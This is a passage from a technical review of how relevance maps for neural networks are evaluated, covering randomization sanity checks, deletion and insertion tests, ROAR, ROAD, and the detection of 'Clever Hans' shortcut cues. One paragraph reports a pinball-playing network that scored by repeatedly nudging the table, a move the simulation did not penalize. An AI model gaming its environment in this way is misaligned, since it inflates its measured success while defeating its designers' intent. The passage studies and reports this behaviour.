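These results do not cover every modern composite. The gamma rule keeps some negative contributions at ordinary settings, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) showed maps from a composite that uses this rule, with γ falling from 1 to 0.01 through the convolutional layers of VGG-16 and LRP-0 above them. When they randomized everything above layer 12, the maps still showed the outline of a fish and the contours of the fingers holding it. They argued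 that a faithful map should still show these features.

### The case against ranking methods by these tests

Binder and colleagues, who include several of LRP's developers, accept that changing a network's weights should change its explanations. But they give three reasons against treating a larger change as a better result.

The first is that noise scores well. One factor in the formula for SSIM is

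(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two patches, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, identical patches give 1 and unrelated patches give about 0.005. A method that produced random dots would therefore get an almost perfect score, although its maps would contain no information. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so part of their success in the test may come from a defect. The test cannot separate the effect of randomizing the network from the noise that was already in the map.

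Second, randomizing the layers from the top down leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the output cannot depend on that patch, whatever the weights above them. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives input from two equally large groups of neurons, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. A theorem in the paper shows that the probability that the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one is at most about 3%.

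Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, the class scores stayed clearly correlated with the originals. The LRP map hardly changed, because most of the relevance passed through the skip connection. Since the network's output had not changed completely, a completely different map would have been misleading.

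This is a good defence against the charge that LRP ignores the weights, but it also reveals a limitation of the maps. In the VGG-16 experiment, the map for the simple sum of activations at layer 12 already resembled the map for the class score. Much of such a map therefore shows what the lower layers respond to, and gives little information about how the classifier used those responses.

The third reason is that the ranking disagrees with tests based on the model's output. On three ImageNet networks, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP scored poorly under randomization. Binder and colleagues then blurred the regions with the highest relevance scores and tracked the fall in the network's output. In this test, the same methods clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that blurring creates unusual images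 and is not a perfect standard either. They prefer it because it tests the trained network that people want to explain, rather than a randomized one that nobody would use.

None of this overturns the cat-and-dog result. Sixt and colleagues compared two classes in one trained network, so neither surviving activations nor skip connections can justify a map that stays the same for both. Success in blurring tests doesn't overturn the result either, because in a photograph with one main object, a map that marks this object for every class can still highlight the regions that matter most to the top class.

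The choice of task also affects the result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) put two objects in each image, such as a shape and a digit, and trained separate networks to identify one or the other. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave visibly different maps for an untrained network. The test therefore did not favor either method on these tasks.

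### Later versions of the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two fixes to the original test. The first averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before the comparison, and randomizes the network from the bottom up. Averaging removes noise, and without it the gradient methods' maps before and after randomization were more alike than the original test had suggested, so these methods lost some of their advantage. On VGG-16, the gap in SSIM between the best and worst methods narrowed from about 0.38 to 0.34, so noise explained only a small part of the gap.

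The second repair compares no maps directly. It sorts a map's scores into bins and computes the entropy ξ, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over the bins. The result is the relative increase after randomizing the whole network:

(ξ after − ξ before) / ξ before

An explanation of a random network should contain less information, so a faithful method should show a rise. This version ranked Guided Backpropagation above the plain gradient, reversing their order in the original test. It also ranked random maps lower than the original test did, as it should, although in some settings Grad-CAM and LRP with the epsilon rule ranked slightly below them.

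The entropy version also misses some changes, because entropy depends on how many pixels have each score, not on where those pixels are. A map that moved from the cat to the dog without changing its scores would have the same entropy, so this test cannot replace a comparison between classes. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), an evaluation on aerial and satellite images, used both.

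Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests themselves were, for instance whether small disturbances changed their rankings. On a scale where 1 is perfect, all the versions scored between 0.52 and 0.74. The entropy version beat the original in 12 of 16 comparisons. No explanation method was consistently best across networks and datasets, and all scored poorly in absolute terms.

Even so, the maps from every method they tested changed to some degree under randomization, including those from Guided Backpropagation and LRP's positive-only rule. This is compatible with Sixt and colleagues' findings because the tests randomize different layers. The positive-only rule's maps depend on what the early layers have learned, such as how to respond to edges and textures. They depend little on the later layers, which turn those responses into a decision between classes.

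### What a pass or a failure licenses

Binder and colleagues recommend using the randomization test only to check whether the weights affect the map at all. Passing the test in that sense shows little else. A program that seeded a random number generator with the network's weights and drew a map from the resulting numbers would score very well. A pass therefore gives no reason to believe that the highlighted pixels affected the network's output, let alone that the network applied a particular rule to them.

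A failure can justify a stronger conclusion if the randomization changed the network's output and the comparison kept the signs of the scores. In that case, the map cannot be used to answer questions that depend on the randomized layers. If those are the last layers, the map cannot show why the network chose one class over another, but it may still show which low-level features the network detects. Sixt and colleagues suggest that this can be enough for tasks such as finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local features are predictive and little in the image points to a competing diagnosis.

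When a map is offered as evidence that a network recognised a cat, the most useful of these tests is to compute the map for "dog" on the same photograph. If the two maps match, the first is not evidence that the network recognised a cat. This test also takes the least computation, because it needs only one more backward pass and no retraining or randomizing.

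## Does removing the highlighted parts change the output?

Perturbation tests remove parts of the image, starting with the most relevant, but unlike randomization tests they leave the trained network unchanged. If the network relied on those parts, the class score should fall quickly. However, an image with parts missing is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because something was removed, regardless of what it was.

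### Deletion and insertion

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, ran an early version of the test on colour photographs. They replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random noise, in order of relevance, until they had replaced 100 squares (about 16% of the image). They averaged the fall in the class score over all the steps. On each of three collections of 5,040 images, LRP's maps produced a larger fall than maps from gradients or from deconvolution, an older backward-pass method. On one collection, the gradient maps did worse than a random order.

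The best-known versions of the test are deletion and insertion, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, defined. Deletion has four steps.

1. Rank the pixels or patches by relevance.
2. Replace the highest-ranked ones with a constant colour, run the network, and record the probability of the class.
3. Continue down the ranking until nothing of the image is left.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction removed, and take the area under the curve.

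A small area means the probability fell early, so smaller is better. Insertion instead starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the most relevant parts first, so a larger area is better.

Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred canvas for the insertion test because a classifier may label an oval piece of a photograph "balloon" when it appears on a plain canvas. Blurring makes such mistakes less likely. They didn't use it for the deletion test because a good classifier can often infer the missing detail in a small blurred region from the surroundings.

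Researchers still use both tests to check maps before drawing conclusions from them. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) tested Grad-CAM maps with deletion, insertion and weight randomization, and concluded that their network's predictions depend on the signing hand.

### Why deletion and insertion can disagree

Suppose a picture shows two cups side by side, each filling two patches, a top and a base. A network gives "cup" a probability of 0.9 if at least one whole cup is visible, and 0.1 otherwise. The "tops map" ranks the patches in the order left top, right top, left base, right base. The "left-cup map" ranks them left top, left base, right top, right base. The table shows the probability after each step and the area under the curve formed by joining the points with straight lines.

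| Patches removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, tops map | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Deletion, left-cup map | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
| Insertion, tops map | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.40 |
| Insertion, left-cup map | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.60 |

The tops map scores better on deletion because removing both tops spoils both cups, while the left-cup map scores better on insertion because its first two patches make a whole cup. Deletion measures how early a map ranks the parts the network needs, and insertion measures how early it ranks parts that are sufficient. When the evidence is redundant, these parts differ, so a lower score on one test doesn't show that a map is wrong.

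The same disagreement occurs with real networks. *RISE* also introduced a method of the same name, which averages many random masks, weighting each by the probability the model gives the class when that mask is applied to the image. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) compared this method with LRP's epsilon rule on 100 ImageNet photographs. LRP did better than RISE on deletion (0.014 against 0.044) but worse on insertion (0.28 against 0.50).

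*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) suggests that sharp maps do well on deletion because they pick out the few regions that lower the score fastest, and that spread-out maps do well on insertion because they add useful secondary information early. The paper favors deletion because its first steps stay close to the original photograph, while insertion from a black canvas starts far from it.

### Removing whole regions

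Neighbouring pixels are so similar that removing one usually doesn't change the output. *IROF* (iterative removal of features; Rieger and Hansen, 2020) therefore removes whole segments. A standard program first divides the image into segments, which are coherent areas such as a patch of fur or sky. The test ranks the segments by their average relevance and replaces them one by one with the dataset's mean colour. After each replacement, it divides the new class score by the original one. The final score is the area over the resulting curve, averaged over many images, and a higher score is better.

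If each cup in the example is one segment, the tops map and the left-cup map both rank the left cup first and get the same IROF score, because IROF does not measure differences within a segment. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) notes that a method that finds the few most damaging pixels can do well on deletion and badly on IROF, while a method that finds the right regions can do the opposite.

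Rieger and Hansen tried IROF on a network that classifies skin diseases. Grad-CAM scored 35.2, integrated gradients 29.2, the plain gradient 25.7 and a random order 19.2. An edge detector, which has no access to the network, scored 30.3, so beating a random order is weak evidence that a map describes the network.

### The holes may cause the drop

The colour used to fill removed parts of an image can change a test's result. Rieger and Hansen used IROF on 40 images to check whether gradient maps did better than a random order. The difference was highly significant when segments were filled with the mean colour (p = 0.0000036), but not statistically significant when they were filled with black (p = 0.12).

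Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the network's unfamiliarity with altered images. Their ImageNet classifier was right on 76.68% of ordinary test images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a constant colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed had survived, but the original network could not use it in that form.

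This is a serious objection to plain deletion. If scattered constant pixels can destroy a prediction wherever they fall, we may learn little from a steep curve about the pixels the map highlighted. Images altered this way are out-of-distribution, meaning they differ systematically from the training data. They fail the second condition in Madsen and colleagues' definition of faithfulness.

### Retraining after removal

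Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain). This test computes a relevance map for every training and test image, replaces the most relevant pixels with the mean colour, trains new networks from scratch on the altered images, and measures their accuracy. Because the new networks were trained on altered images, a fall in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels carried information, rather than that the test images were unfamiliar.

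An artificial dataset shows the benefit of retraining the model after removing inputs. Only four of its 16 inputs carried information about the label, and the experimenters deliberately used the worst possible ranking, with the useless inputs first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the inputs were gone and removal reached the informative ones.

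In ROAR tests on three photo datasets, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than ranking pixels at random. Two other methods did far better. Both combine gradients from several noisy copies of the image, one by averaging their squares and the other by taking their variance. The tests did not include LRP or Grad-CAM.

However, retraining produces a different network from the one the map was made to explain. In the cup example, blanking both tops lowers the original network's probability from 0.9 to 0.1. But a new network trained on pictures without tops could learn to recognise cups by their bases. Accuracy would then hardly fall, so ROAR would give the tops map a bad score even though the original network did depend on those patches.

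Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundancy and suggest measuring accuracy at many levels of removal, so that a sudden drop appears when the last copy of the evidence is removed. This can reveal redundant evidence in the data, but not which copy the original network used.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, give an even simpler case. An image has two pixels, and its label is the value of the first. Suppose a badly trained network relies on the second pixel. A faithful map marks the second pixel, but after that pixel is removed, a retrained network can still predict the label from the first. A map that marks the first pixel whatever the network does gets a better ROAR score. ROAR therefore measures where the data contain information about the label, which matches what the network used only if the network learned to use that information.

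ROAR also requires a lot of computation. Rieger and Hansen estimated that evaluating their handful of methods with it would take 241 days on eight graphics processors.

### Less artificial filling

Retraining creates another problem, which Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, call class information leakage. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so the test blanks the object out. The retrained network can then infer the answer from the position of the blank, so its accuracy stays high and the map wrongly gets a low score.

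To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues trained networks on only the shapes of the areas removed from images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With one method's maps, these networks reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for networks trained on the full images.

The ROAD (remove and debias) test makes the filling hard to notice. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving 1/6 to each direct neighbour and 1/12 to each diagonal one. Where neighbours are missing too, it solves for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise.

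The new filling made the results more consistent. When removed pixels were filled with a constant colour, the ranking of eight methods from removing the most relevant pixels first had no correlation with the ranking from removing the least relevant first (−0.01). With the new filling, the correlation was 0.61. The rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely (correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders of removal), so Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining. One evaluation then took 33 seconds, compared with more than an hour for ROAR.

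Because the network isn't retrained, the test again measures the original network, which is an advantage over ROAR. But the two orders of removal still agreed only moderately, at 0.58. Rong and colleagues suggest that some of the remaining disagreement is legitimate, because a method may be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones. Better filling also doesn't address redundant evidence, such as a second cup.

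### Blurred maps score better

ROAR and ROAD are both biased towards smooth maps. Song and colleagues blurred existing maps, without using the image or the network, and reran both tests. Blurring cannot add information about the network, because processing a signal cannot increase the information it contains about its source (the data processing inequality). Yet a Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81.

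The shape of the removed area explains much of this. On photographs of 200 bird species, Song and colleagues removed half of each image at random and retrained the network. Accuracy was 71% when the removed pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed a single rectangle. Neither pattern used information about the network, but scattered pixels are easy to guess from their neighbours, while a rectangle can hide a whole bird. Across methods, the smoothness of the removed areas accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy.

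This casts doubt on the success of the two methods that did well in Hooker and colleagues' experiment, since removing the pixels they highlighted tended to remove whole objects. Blurring had no consistent effect on Grad-CAM's ROAR scores, presumably because its maps are already coarse. A removal test may therefore favour Grad-CAM over a pixel-level LRP map for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. Song and colleagues recommend reporting a map's smoothness next to its score.

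### Masking attention to a patch

A transformer can process an image with some patches missing. Attention masking sets the attention weights for a removed patch to zero, so no other token can use it and the experimenter does not have to choose replacement pixels. A convolutional network has no equally direct way to leave out a patch.

This avoids false edges and strange colours, but the removal still has side effects. The remaining patches receive more attention, which can itself change the output, as in the two-token example from the section on transformers. A model that has rarely been given incomplete images may also respond unusually to them. Masking a patch, like filling it, has no effect when another patch supplies the same evidence.

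### A comparison on breast MRI

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared attention masking with three kinds of filling. They used 1,022 single-breast MRI scans labelled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant", and reserved 116 for testing. Their model applies a vision transformer to every slice of the scan and a second transformer to combine the slices. It classified 57% of the test scans correctly. It did best at separating malignant cases from the rest, although it found only 53% of them.

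The study covered seven methods. Last-layer Attention displays the final layer's attention weights, and Attention Rollout combines the weights of all layers. Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR also use the gradient of a class score. The other two were Grad-CAM and HiResCAM.

For deletion, the experimenters removed patches in steps of 5%. They either filled the patches with black or white values outside the range of any test scan, filled them with the scan's own darkest value, or masked attention to them. The table gives the area under the curve, where lower is better, for the methods that produce a separate map for each class.

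| Map | Black | White | Darkest value in scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 or 0.445 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

(The paper reports two different scores for GMAR with attention masking.)

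With black filling, every method scored between 0.346 and 0.358, close to the 0.355 of a random order. The random order's area was much smaller with black patches than with attention masking, so black patches ruined the prediction almost wherever they fell. With attention masking, random removal did less harm and the better maps stood out clearly. Someone who ran only the black-filling test would wrongly conclude that none of the maps was useful.

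In tests by Poolpol and colleagues, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout were the top two methods under all four replacement strategies, sometimes swapping places by margins well within the statistical uncertainty. HiResCAM was last or close to it. The replacement strategy had a much larger effect on how far the methods scored from chance than on their order. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement strategy.

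The proof that HiResCAM is exact for some convolutional networks does not cover transformers, so Grad-CAM's lead over HiResCAM does not contradict it. The lead also does not settle which method is more faithful in general. In the malignant case the paper shows, Grad-CAM's map was more diffuse than the others, so a bias towards smooth maps might have helped it.

The ranking of the top methods also depended on the measure. Over the first 30% of deletion, Gradient Attention Rollout did slightly better than Grad-CAM (0.110 against 0.117). On insertion, where higher is better, Grad-CAM led with 0.637, against 0.621 for Gradient Attention Rollout and 0.583 for HiResCAM.

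### Class-specific maps

Last-layer Attention and Attention Rollout give the same map for every class. This puts them at a disadvantage in a deletion test, which tracks the probability of one class. Their maps highlight evidence against that class as well as evidence for it. Removing both lowers the probability more slowly than removing only the evidence for the class.

Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient-based method's maps over the three classes to compare the methods on equal terms. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, near the 0.512 for a random order. Gradient Attention Rollout's score worsened from 0.336 to 0.409, close to those of Last-layer Attention (0.407) and Attention Rollout (0.413). The scores for HiResCAM and Grad-SAM hardly changed.

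They infer that part of the advantage of class-specific methods comes from being given the class, rather than from explaining the model better. This is plausible, but the averaged versions also replaced the usual ReLU with absolute gradients. Taking absolute values removes the distinction between evidence for and against a class, which may explain some of Grad-CAM's decline. Either way, a fair comparison should not set a map for "malignant" against a map that isn't specific to any class.

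The results come from one task and one model of moderate accuracy. Poolpol and colleagues argue that low accuracy does not invalidate the test, since a faithful map should describe a poor model as accurately as a good one. That is true by definition, but the ranking could still differ for a stronger model.

### Choosing methods by their test scores

LRP, which the breast MRI study did not include, did very well when tested on models of gene activity. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that take measurements from a single cell, with one or more tokens per gene. A simple classifier on top predicts the cell type. They altered the genes in order of relevance and calculated the same removal gap that You and colleagues used for BERT, where a larger gap is better.

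| Method | Cell2Sentence (Pythia-410M) | Cell2Sentence (Gemma2-2B) | scGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP's attention rule | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| AttnLRP's attention rule | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient times input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.017 | −0.002 | 0.885 |
| Random order | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

LRP scored highest on all three models, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the same kind of test to choose its rules for each model, so its best scores partly reflect that selection. Choosing between the two attention rules cannot explain the whole result, because the worse rule still beat every other method on every model. On the Pythia-410M version of Cell2Sentence, though, its lead over integrated gradients was only 1.198 to 1.160, which tuning could easily explain.

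A separate experiment in the same study is a more direct check. It used another model, which predicts how a cell responds when one gene is altered and has a dedicated input that identifies that gene. Removing this input produced changes in the output that had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the relevance LRP had assigned to it. This is good evidence that, for this input and this model, relevance reflects how much the model relies on the input.

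Some recent methods optimise the test score directly. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide an image into regions, try many combinations, and keep those that give the strongest response from the model. In one example, starting the search from such a combination raised the insertion score from 0.772 to 0.889.

The regions found this way can be useful. Masks based on them corrected 94% and 96% of the test cases in which two image-and-text models had given false answers about what was in a picture. But a high insertion score for such a method mostly shows that the search succeeded, because the method searches for regions with high scores. A more independent check would remove the regions in a way not used in the search. For example, if the search used filled images, the check could use attention masking.

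## Can a relevance map reveal that a model relies on the wrong cue?

The best argument for relevance maps is that they can draw attention to a cue nobody had thought of testing, and an experiment can then confirm that the model depends on it. For this purpose, a map only has to be right often enough to be worth following up. LRP has uncovered several cues in this way, including one in a standard benchmark. In controlled tests, however, maps have often missed cues the user did not already suspect, and have marked cues the model did not use.

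### The horse classifier and the source tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two image classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small patches of an image. Both recognised horses with high accuracy. The network's LRP maps marked the horse and its rider, but for some photographs the Fisher vector classifier's maps marked the lower left corner, which contained a line of text naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed before that it was distinctive of that class.

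The experimenters then tested the tag directly by cutting it out of horse photographs, which greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but left the network's output almost unchanged. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". The second result is especially convincing because damage to an image might lower any class score but would not normally cause a classifier to label a car as a horse.

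Researchers call a model that relies on the wrong cue a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended signals from the people around it. Ordinary testing does not expose these models, because the test data usually contain the same cue. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), experimenters deliberately added coughs to the speech recordings labelled "happy". They measured the classifier's AUC for "happy", which is the probability that a random "happy" recording gets a higher score than a random recording of another kind. The AUC rose from 0.761 to 0.943, so by this measure alone the classifier trained on coughs looked better.

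A map can also prompt researchers to look more closely at a model's behaviour. Lapuschkin and colleagues computed LRP maps for a network that played an Atari pinball game extremely well, and noticed that the flippers had almost no relevance. They went back to the recorded games and found that the network moved the ball to a high-scoring switch, then kept nudging the table to make the ball pass over the switch repeatedly. The simulation allowed this, but a real pinball machine would have registered a tilt and ended the turn.

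### Sorting maps into clusters

A map cannot reveal a cue that is missing from the image. Four fifths of the horse photographs had no tag, so someone who checked only a few maps could easily have missed the problem. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps of a whole class into groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes the procedure in detail.

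1. Compute an LRP map for every image of the class, and shrink the maps to make the comparison faster and more robust.
2. Compute the similarity of each pair of maps, for example as exp(−‖h₁ − h₂‖² / 2σ²). This is 1 for identical maps and approaches 0 as they differ, at a rate set by σ. Keep only the similarities between near neighbours.
3. Form the matrix L = I − D⁻¹S, where S contains the similarities and D contains each map's total similarity to the others.
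4. Find the eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues, use them as coordinates for the maps, and group the maps with a standard clustering program.

The eigenvalues also indicate the number of groups. Suppose there are four maps in two pairs, where the maps within each pair are identical and the pairs have no similarity to each other. If each map's similarity to itself is left out, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the gap after the two zeros indicates two groups.

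SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps. One marked horses and riders, one marked hurdles and other riding equipment, and two marked the source tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. SpRAy also found a fault in the deep network that people had missed when they inspected maps from all 20 classes by hand. The experimenters had padded the borders of photographs to make them square, and the padding on aeroplane photographs was mostly plain blue. One group of aeroplane maps marked this padding, and changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

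A person still has to look at each group SpRAy finds and decide whether it is faulty, recognising that padding, unlike a wing, is no reason to answer "aeroplane". The groups also have to be distinct. Delzer and Bender give an easy example with handwritten digits, where half of the zeros were red and all other digits were white. The maps of the zeros formed two clear groups, one for colour and one for shape.

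Their own tests were harder because they had little data and a cue that nearly always accompanied the class. They used SpRAy to label which images contained the cue, so that other methods could correct the model. SpRAy worked poorly when the features were complex. It also worked poorly when some combinations of class and cue were very rare, presumably because a handful of unusual maps is too few to form a recognisable group. This is a serious limitation in medicine, where data are often scarce.

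### Foundation models

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) cites evidence that foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data for many later uses, still learn irrelevant features. More data and training without labels have not prevented this.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, used BiLRP, an extension of LRP, to find wrong cues that several foundation models of the time relied on. These models turn an image into a list of numbers, its representation, and similar images should get similar representations. BiLRP divides the similarity of two images' representations among pairs of features, one from each image, so it needs no labels and no particular task.

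One model, PubMedCLIP, was trained on medical images. The experimenters added a classifier that used its representations to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Average accuracy over the two classes was 88.6%. But the scans came from two collections, and all the errors were in the smaller, more varied one, where the classifier labeled 40% of the scans without COVID-19 as positive. For pairs of COVID-19 scans, BiLRP attributed their similarity to written annotations in both. This could explain the false positives, since text does not reliably separate positive from negative scans within that collection.

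They found other cues in general-purpose models, and checked them by measuring accuracy on images where the cue no longer indicated the class.

| Model and task | Cue | Original accuracy | Accuracy when the cue is uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, types of truck | Logo in the corner | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR, types of fish | People in the picture | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins, types of fish | People in the picture | 83.1% | 75.6% |

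The falls are modest compared with the Ferrari that was classified as a horse, so these models also used a lot of other information. Part of each fall may have occurred because the images were harder or less familiar. However, a conventionally trained model was generally more stable on the same images, which suggests that the cues account for some of the difference. CLIP relied on the logo for garbage trucks, but SimCLR and Barlow Twins did not, so the training method affected which cue a model used.

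### Planted cues

Cases where a map revealed a wrong cue cannot show how often maps fail, because nobody knows how many cues the maps missed. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built models that depended on a known cue and asked whether explanations would reveal it to someone who did not know about it.

The models estimated bone age from X-rays of hands, graded arthritis from X-rays of knees, or identified dog breeds. The experimenters added a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images for one class. They then added the same cue to images the model had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of these images switched to the cue's class, the model counted as faulty. A model counted as sound if fewer than 10% switched, for every cue and class.

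The study covered the plain gradient, integrated gradients, Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. It did not cover LRP or Grad-CAM, so its numbers do not apply to them directly. The table gives the results for dog breeds and the text tag, with similarity measured by SSIM, where 1 means identical.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
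|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model's map of a tagged image, and an ideal map that marks only the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Sound model's map of a tagged image, and the same ideal map | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Faulty and sound models' maps of an untagged image | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

The top row shows that a relevance map can help a user who already suspects the tag. If the model relies on the tag, and the user computes the map for the right class on an image that contains the tag, the map marks it clearly.

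The middle row undermines that result, because the sound models' maps marked the tag almost as strongly. For the plain gradient, they even resembled the ideal map slightly more than the faulty model's maps did. A highlighted tag was therefore very weak evidence that the model depended on it. The two kinds of model were easier to tell apart on the hand X-rays, where Guided Backpropagation scored 0.81 for the faulty model and 0.61 for the sound one. One likely reason the sound models' maps marked the tag is that it has sharp edges, which gradients can mark even in an untrained network. The definition of a sound model also allows the tag to affect the class score slightly, as long as it rarely changes the answer.

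The bottom row concerns someone who doesn't know about the tag and has only ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this person, but their numbers are less clear. By their own rule of thumb, a similarity of about 0.4 is weak, so the two models' maps did differ. However, a user normally has no sound copy of the model for comparison, and even a visible difference on an untagged image would not show that the model relies on a tag.

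### Cues without a place of their own

All four methods did worst with the blurred background, even when the user knew about it. A relevance map shows which parts of an image matter to the model, but not which property of those parts matters. If a map marks the grass behind a dog, the model may be responding to the colour of the grass, its texture or its blur. The same difficulty arises for the cues in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, which notes that attribution methods can miss a model's sensitivity to geometric transformations.

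Kauffmann and colleagues found a way around this for one kind of cue. They studied a model that detects faulty products by comparing a photograph, pixel by pixel, with photographs of good ones. Its LRP maps mostly marked the actual defects, but some relevance was spread over the background for no obvious reason. They then added a step before the model that converts the image into frequencies (low ones describe broad shapes, high ones fine detail) and another that converts it back. The two steps cancel out, so the model's output stays the same, but the researchers could stop LRP between them and assign relevance to frequencies. Much of the unexplained relevance belonged to high frequencies.

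This suggested testing the model on images from a better resizing program, which smooths away fine detail. The model should do worse on these images despite their better quality, and the share of defective products it missed did rise, from 4% to 26%. The example shows that relevance can refer to frequencies instead of places in an image, but somebody had to think of frequencies first. Revealing an unsuspected cue of another kind would have required a different conversion.

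### Can a computer see what people miss?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that maps contain more information about unknown cues than Adebayo and colleagues' measures suggested. They first showed that those measures are hard to interpret. In a toy task with a planted stripe, a map of noise scored 0.965 for similarity to the correct answer, compared with 1.000 for an ideal map.

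Their alternative replaces the human reader with a program. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a second classifier to tell from a single map which kind of model had produced it. They used maps from 70 models of each kind for training and maps from the other 30 of each kind for testing. The score is the classifier's accuracy, and 50% means that the maps contain no usable information.

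The maps came from integrated gradients, and the images showed simple computer-drawn shapes. On flat shapes, the classifier's accuracy was 80% for a planted square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole image, even though the noise has no location. On three-dimensional scenes, it was between 99% and 100% for all three cues. More surprisingly, accuracy on the three-dimensional scenes was at least 98% even when the image contained no cue and belonged to an unrelated class, and people could see nothing suspicious in those maps.

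So reliance on a cue can leave traces throughout a model's maps, which counters the claim that the maps don't contain this information. Nobody told the detector what the cue looked like, but it learned to recognise the traces from 140 models that the experimenters had sorted in advance, all involving the same cue. An engineer with one model and no idea what might be wrong with it has no such training set, so the study doesn't give that engineer a way to extract the information.

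### Suppressor variables

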